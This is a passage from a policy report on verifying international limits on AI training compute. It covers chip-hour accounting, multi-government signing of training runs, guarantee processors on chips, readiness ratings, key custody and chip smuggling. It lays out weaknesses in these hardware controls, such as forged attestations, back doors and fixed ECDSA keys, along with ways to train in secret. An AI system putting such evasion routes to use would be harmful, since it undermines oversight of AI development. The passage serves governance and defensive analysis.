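A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the inspectors have to account for at least 147 million of them, or 68%. But two sites of this size that each account for 80% of their hours would have 86 million unexplained hours between them, enough for the run if they can train one model together. The inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained hours from every site in the country.

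The two states would confirm that the declared work is real by repeating parts of it in a data centre that both trust, as Shavit proposed. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", because each state must be confident that the machines will not leak its weights or data. Each would also wonder whether the other had tampered with the chips before they arrived.

#### Approving a run before it starts

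Other proposals would prevent a forbidden run instead of detecting it. Ansari describes several in which a large run can start only after several governments have signed it, much as two officers must turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile. Such a system might work like this:

1. The developer writes a plan with digests of the code and data, a limit on the number of operations, a list of chips and an expiry date.
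2. Each government examines the plan and, if it agrees, signs the plan's digest with a key in its own HSM.
3. The chips verify the signatures, start the run if there are enough of them, and stop at the limit or the expiry date.

The number of signatures required determines who can block a run. If m of n governments must sign, any n − m + 1 of them can block it. If five governments must all sign, any one of them can block every run. If only three of the five must sign, three allies can approve their own runs and refuse everyone else's. Two rival blocs would probably insist on at least one signature from each side.

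These signatures show that the governments approved a plan, but not that the developer followed it. An HSM cannot check whether the developer did, so something next to the AI chip has to monitor the run.

#### Guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues propose a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a second processor that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and handles all data going in and out. It could count operations, hash the training data, and sign a statement that certain operations did not take place. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its keys and may blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

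A separate design by Petrie spreads the control over thousands of small blocks on the AI chip itself. Each block stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. Ansari thinks this budget is tight, because protection against power measurements and voltage glitches would need more space.

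Another weakness of the blocks is that they verify licences with ECDSA, using public keys fixed in the silicon. Anyone who finds a way to compute the private key can license every chip with the matching public key, and nobody can correct this with a software update. After the findings of late 2026, a designer would do better to use hash-based signatures, though these may need larger blocks.

### How close the proposals are

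Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a scale of four steps: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative. These are the ratings that matter most here:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | No technical obstacle, but it takes many people and cannot be continuous |
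| Registry of AI chips | Near-term | Few factories make advanced chips |
| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term | The hardware exists, but its designers did not expect a state to attack its own chips |
| Checking training records | Requires R&D | Nobody has a method that is both provably secure and efficient |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D | Nobody has built one and tested it against physical attack |
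| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype exists |

HSMs can already require several officers to sign, but joint approval still has a low rating because problems harder than collecting signatures remain unsolved. Ansari lists them: who manages the keys, which governments take part, how long approval may delay a run, and what happens when a government does not answer.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. In a companion survey of controls on models in use, published in September 2026, Ansari gives rough times for the same scale, two to three years for "near-term" and five to ten for "requires R&D".

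Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in 2026, enough chips would therefore be in use between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because governments can impose such designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. That concentration might end by 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

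Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in November 2024. They thought engineers could design and test one form of guarantee processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips, which would avoid most of the wait for new ones. In April 2026 Ansari still found no design that anyone had built and tested, so the estimate probably reflects the difficulty of the engineering more than anyone's willingness to pay for it. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and install cameras need to rely much less on cryptography.

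### Who should hold the keys

Whoever controls a signing key can validly sign a false statement, refuse to sign a true one, or give in to pressure. Keeping the key in an HSM prevents copying, but it does not prevent any of these.

| Holder | What it could falsely sign | What it could block | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A false training record, or a substituted model | Its own releases and reports | Its home government |
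| Chip maker | Attestations from chips that don't exist, or firmware that ignores the rules | Its customers' chips, if they need licences or updates from it | The government of the country where it is based |
| Regulator | Approval of a model that nobody tested | Every release that needs its approval | Its own government or courts |
| Several states jointly | A false approval, if enough of them collude | Any run, if enough of them refuse | No single state, but perhaps a strong ally |

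In an agreement between rival states, the chip maker is the most worrying key holder. If the United States could compel an American chip maker to certify a false attestation key, China would have little reason to trust that maker's attestations about American data centres. Joint control of the keys addresses this problem best, but a dispute between the governments could stop legitimate work.

The developer can sign the weights and the training record, the chip maker can certify the hardware, and the regulator can sign the approval, so no single key holder has to sign everything. An inspector who requires all three signatures is protected against one dishonest key holder, as long as the others check their own part independently. However, any of the three can then block the process by refusing to sign. Publishing every signature in a transparency log would also help, because a government that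 secretly compelled a signature would leave evidence of it.

### Whether a rival would accept a FIPS certificate

A rival state could accept the requirements of FIPS 140-3, which come from an international standard, but it would have less reason to trust the American and Canadian agencies that certify devices. One of them, NIST, standardised a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 and withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA had designed it with a back door. American officials would presumably be just as wary of an HSM that only China had certified.

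The states could instead test devices together. Each side would pick some at random from a shared delivery, take them apart and compare them with a published design. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, partly so that outsiders can inspect them. If a tenth of the devices had a back door, a random sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, as with spot checks of training records. A back door in the design itself would be in every device, and dismantling more of them would not help if the inspectors did not recognise it.

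When both sides must sign a statement, an easier solution is for each to bring its own HSM. A back door in one state's device would expose that state's key, but a forger would still need the other state's key.

### The case against

Of the objections, cost has the least evidence on either side. The extra transistors are cheap, and by one estimate the servers for checking chips' locations would cost under $1 million over several years. But nobody has published how much an AI chip would slow down if a guarantee processor handled all its data. Even a slowdown of a few percent would be expensive across a large data centre.

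Concentration of power is a more serious objection. A government that can refuse a licence can switch off another country's data centres, and at present that government would most likely be the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures that put the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%. Within a country, large AI companies could use licensing to shut out smaller rivals and academics, and an oppressive government could use a chip registry against its opponents.

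Proponents answer that several governments can share the power to approve runs. They also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states but cannot switch off a reactor. Ansari suggests copying its standard of evidence. The seals on a chip do not have to defeat a determined state, as long as tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. This aim is reasonable given the cheap physical attacks on today's TEEs, and it favors chips that report to inspectors over chips that can be disabled remotely. Petrie and colleagues themselves doubt that states would accept fully automatic enforcement, partly because it would seem to violate their sovereignty.

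Gomes accepts much of the objection but argues that restricting access to open-weight models pushes people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. He would let the weights circulate and put attestation in the chips that run them, under an international body similar to the IAEA. This would help countries that cannot train their own models. But small models already run on ordinary computers without such chips, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem.

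Every proposal here has the same problem, because an unregistered chip produces no log. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. At the speed used in the earlier example, they would take about 18 months to complete a run of 10^26 operations, or less if better algorithms reduced the computation required. A state could also spread training over many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project exchanged updates only every 38 minutes.

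Proponents reply that it is easier to follow chips than to search for hidden data centres. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make the more advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and later ask its owner to show it. For chips already sold, they would have to rely on sales records and owners' declarations. A large hidden site also uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect, though neither distinguishes AI training from other heavy computing. Scher and Thiergart also recommend staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which can expose a secret training run even if none of its chips were registered.
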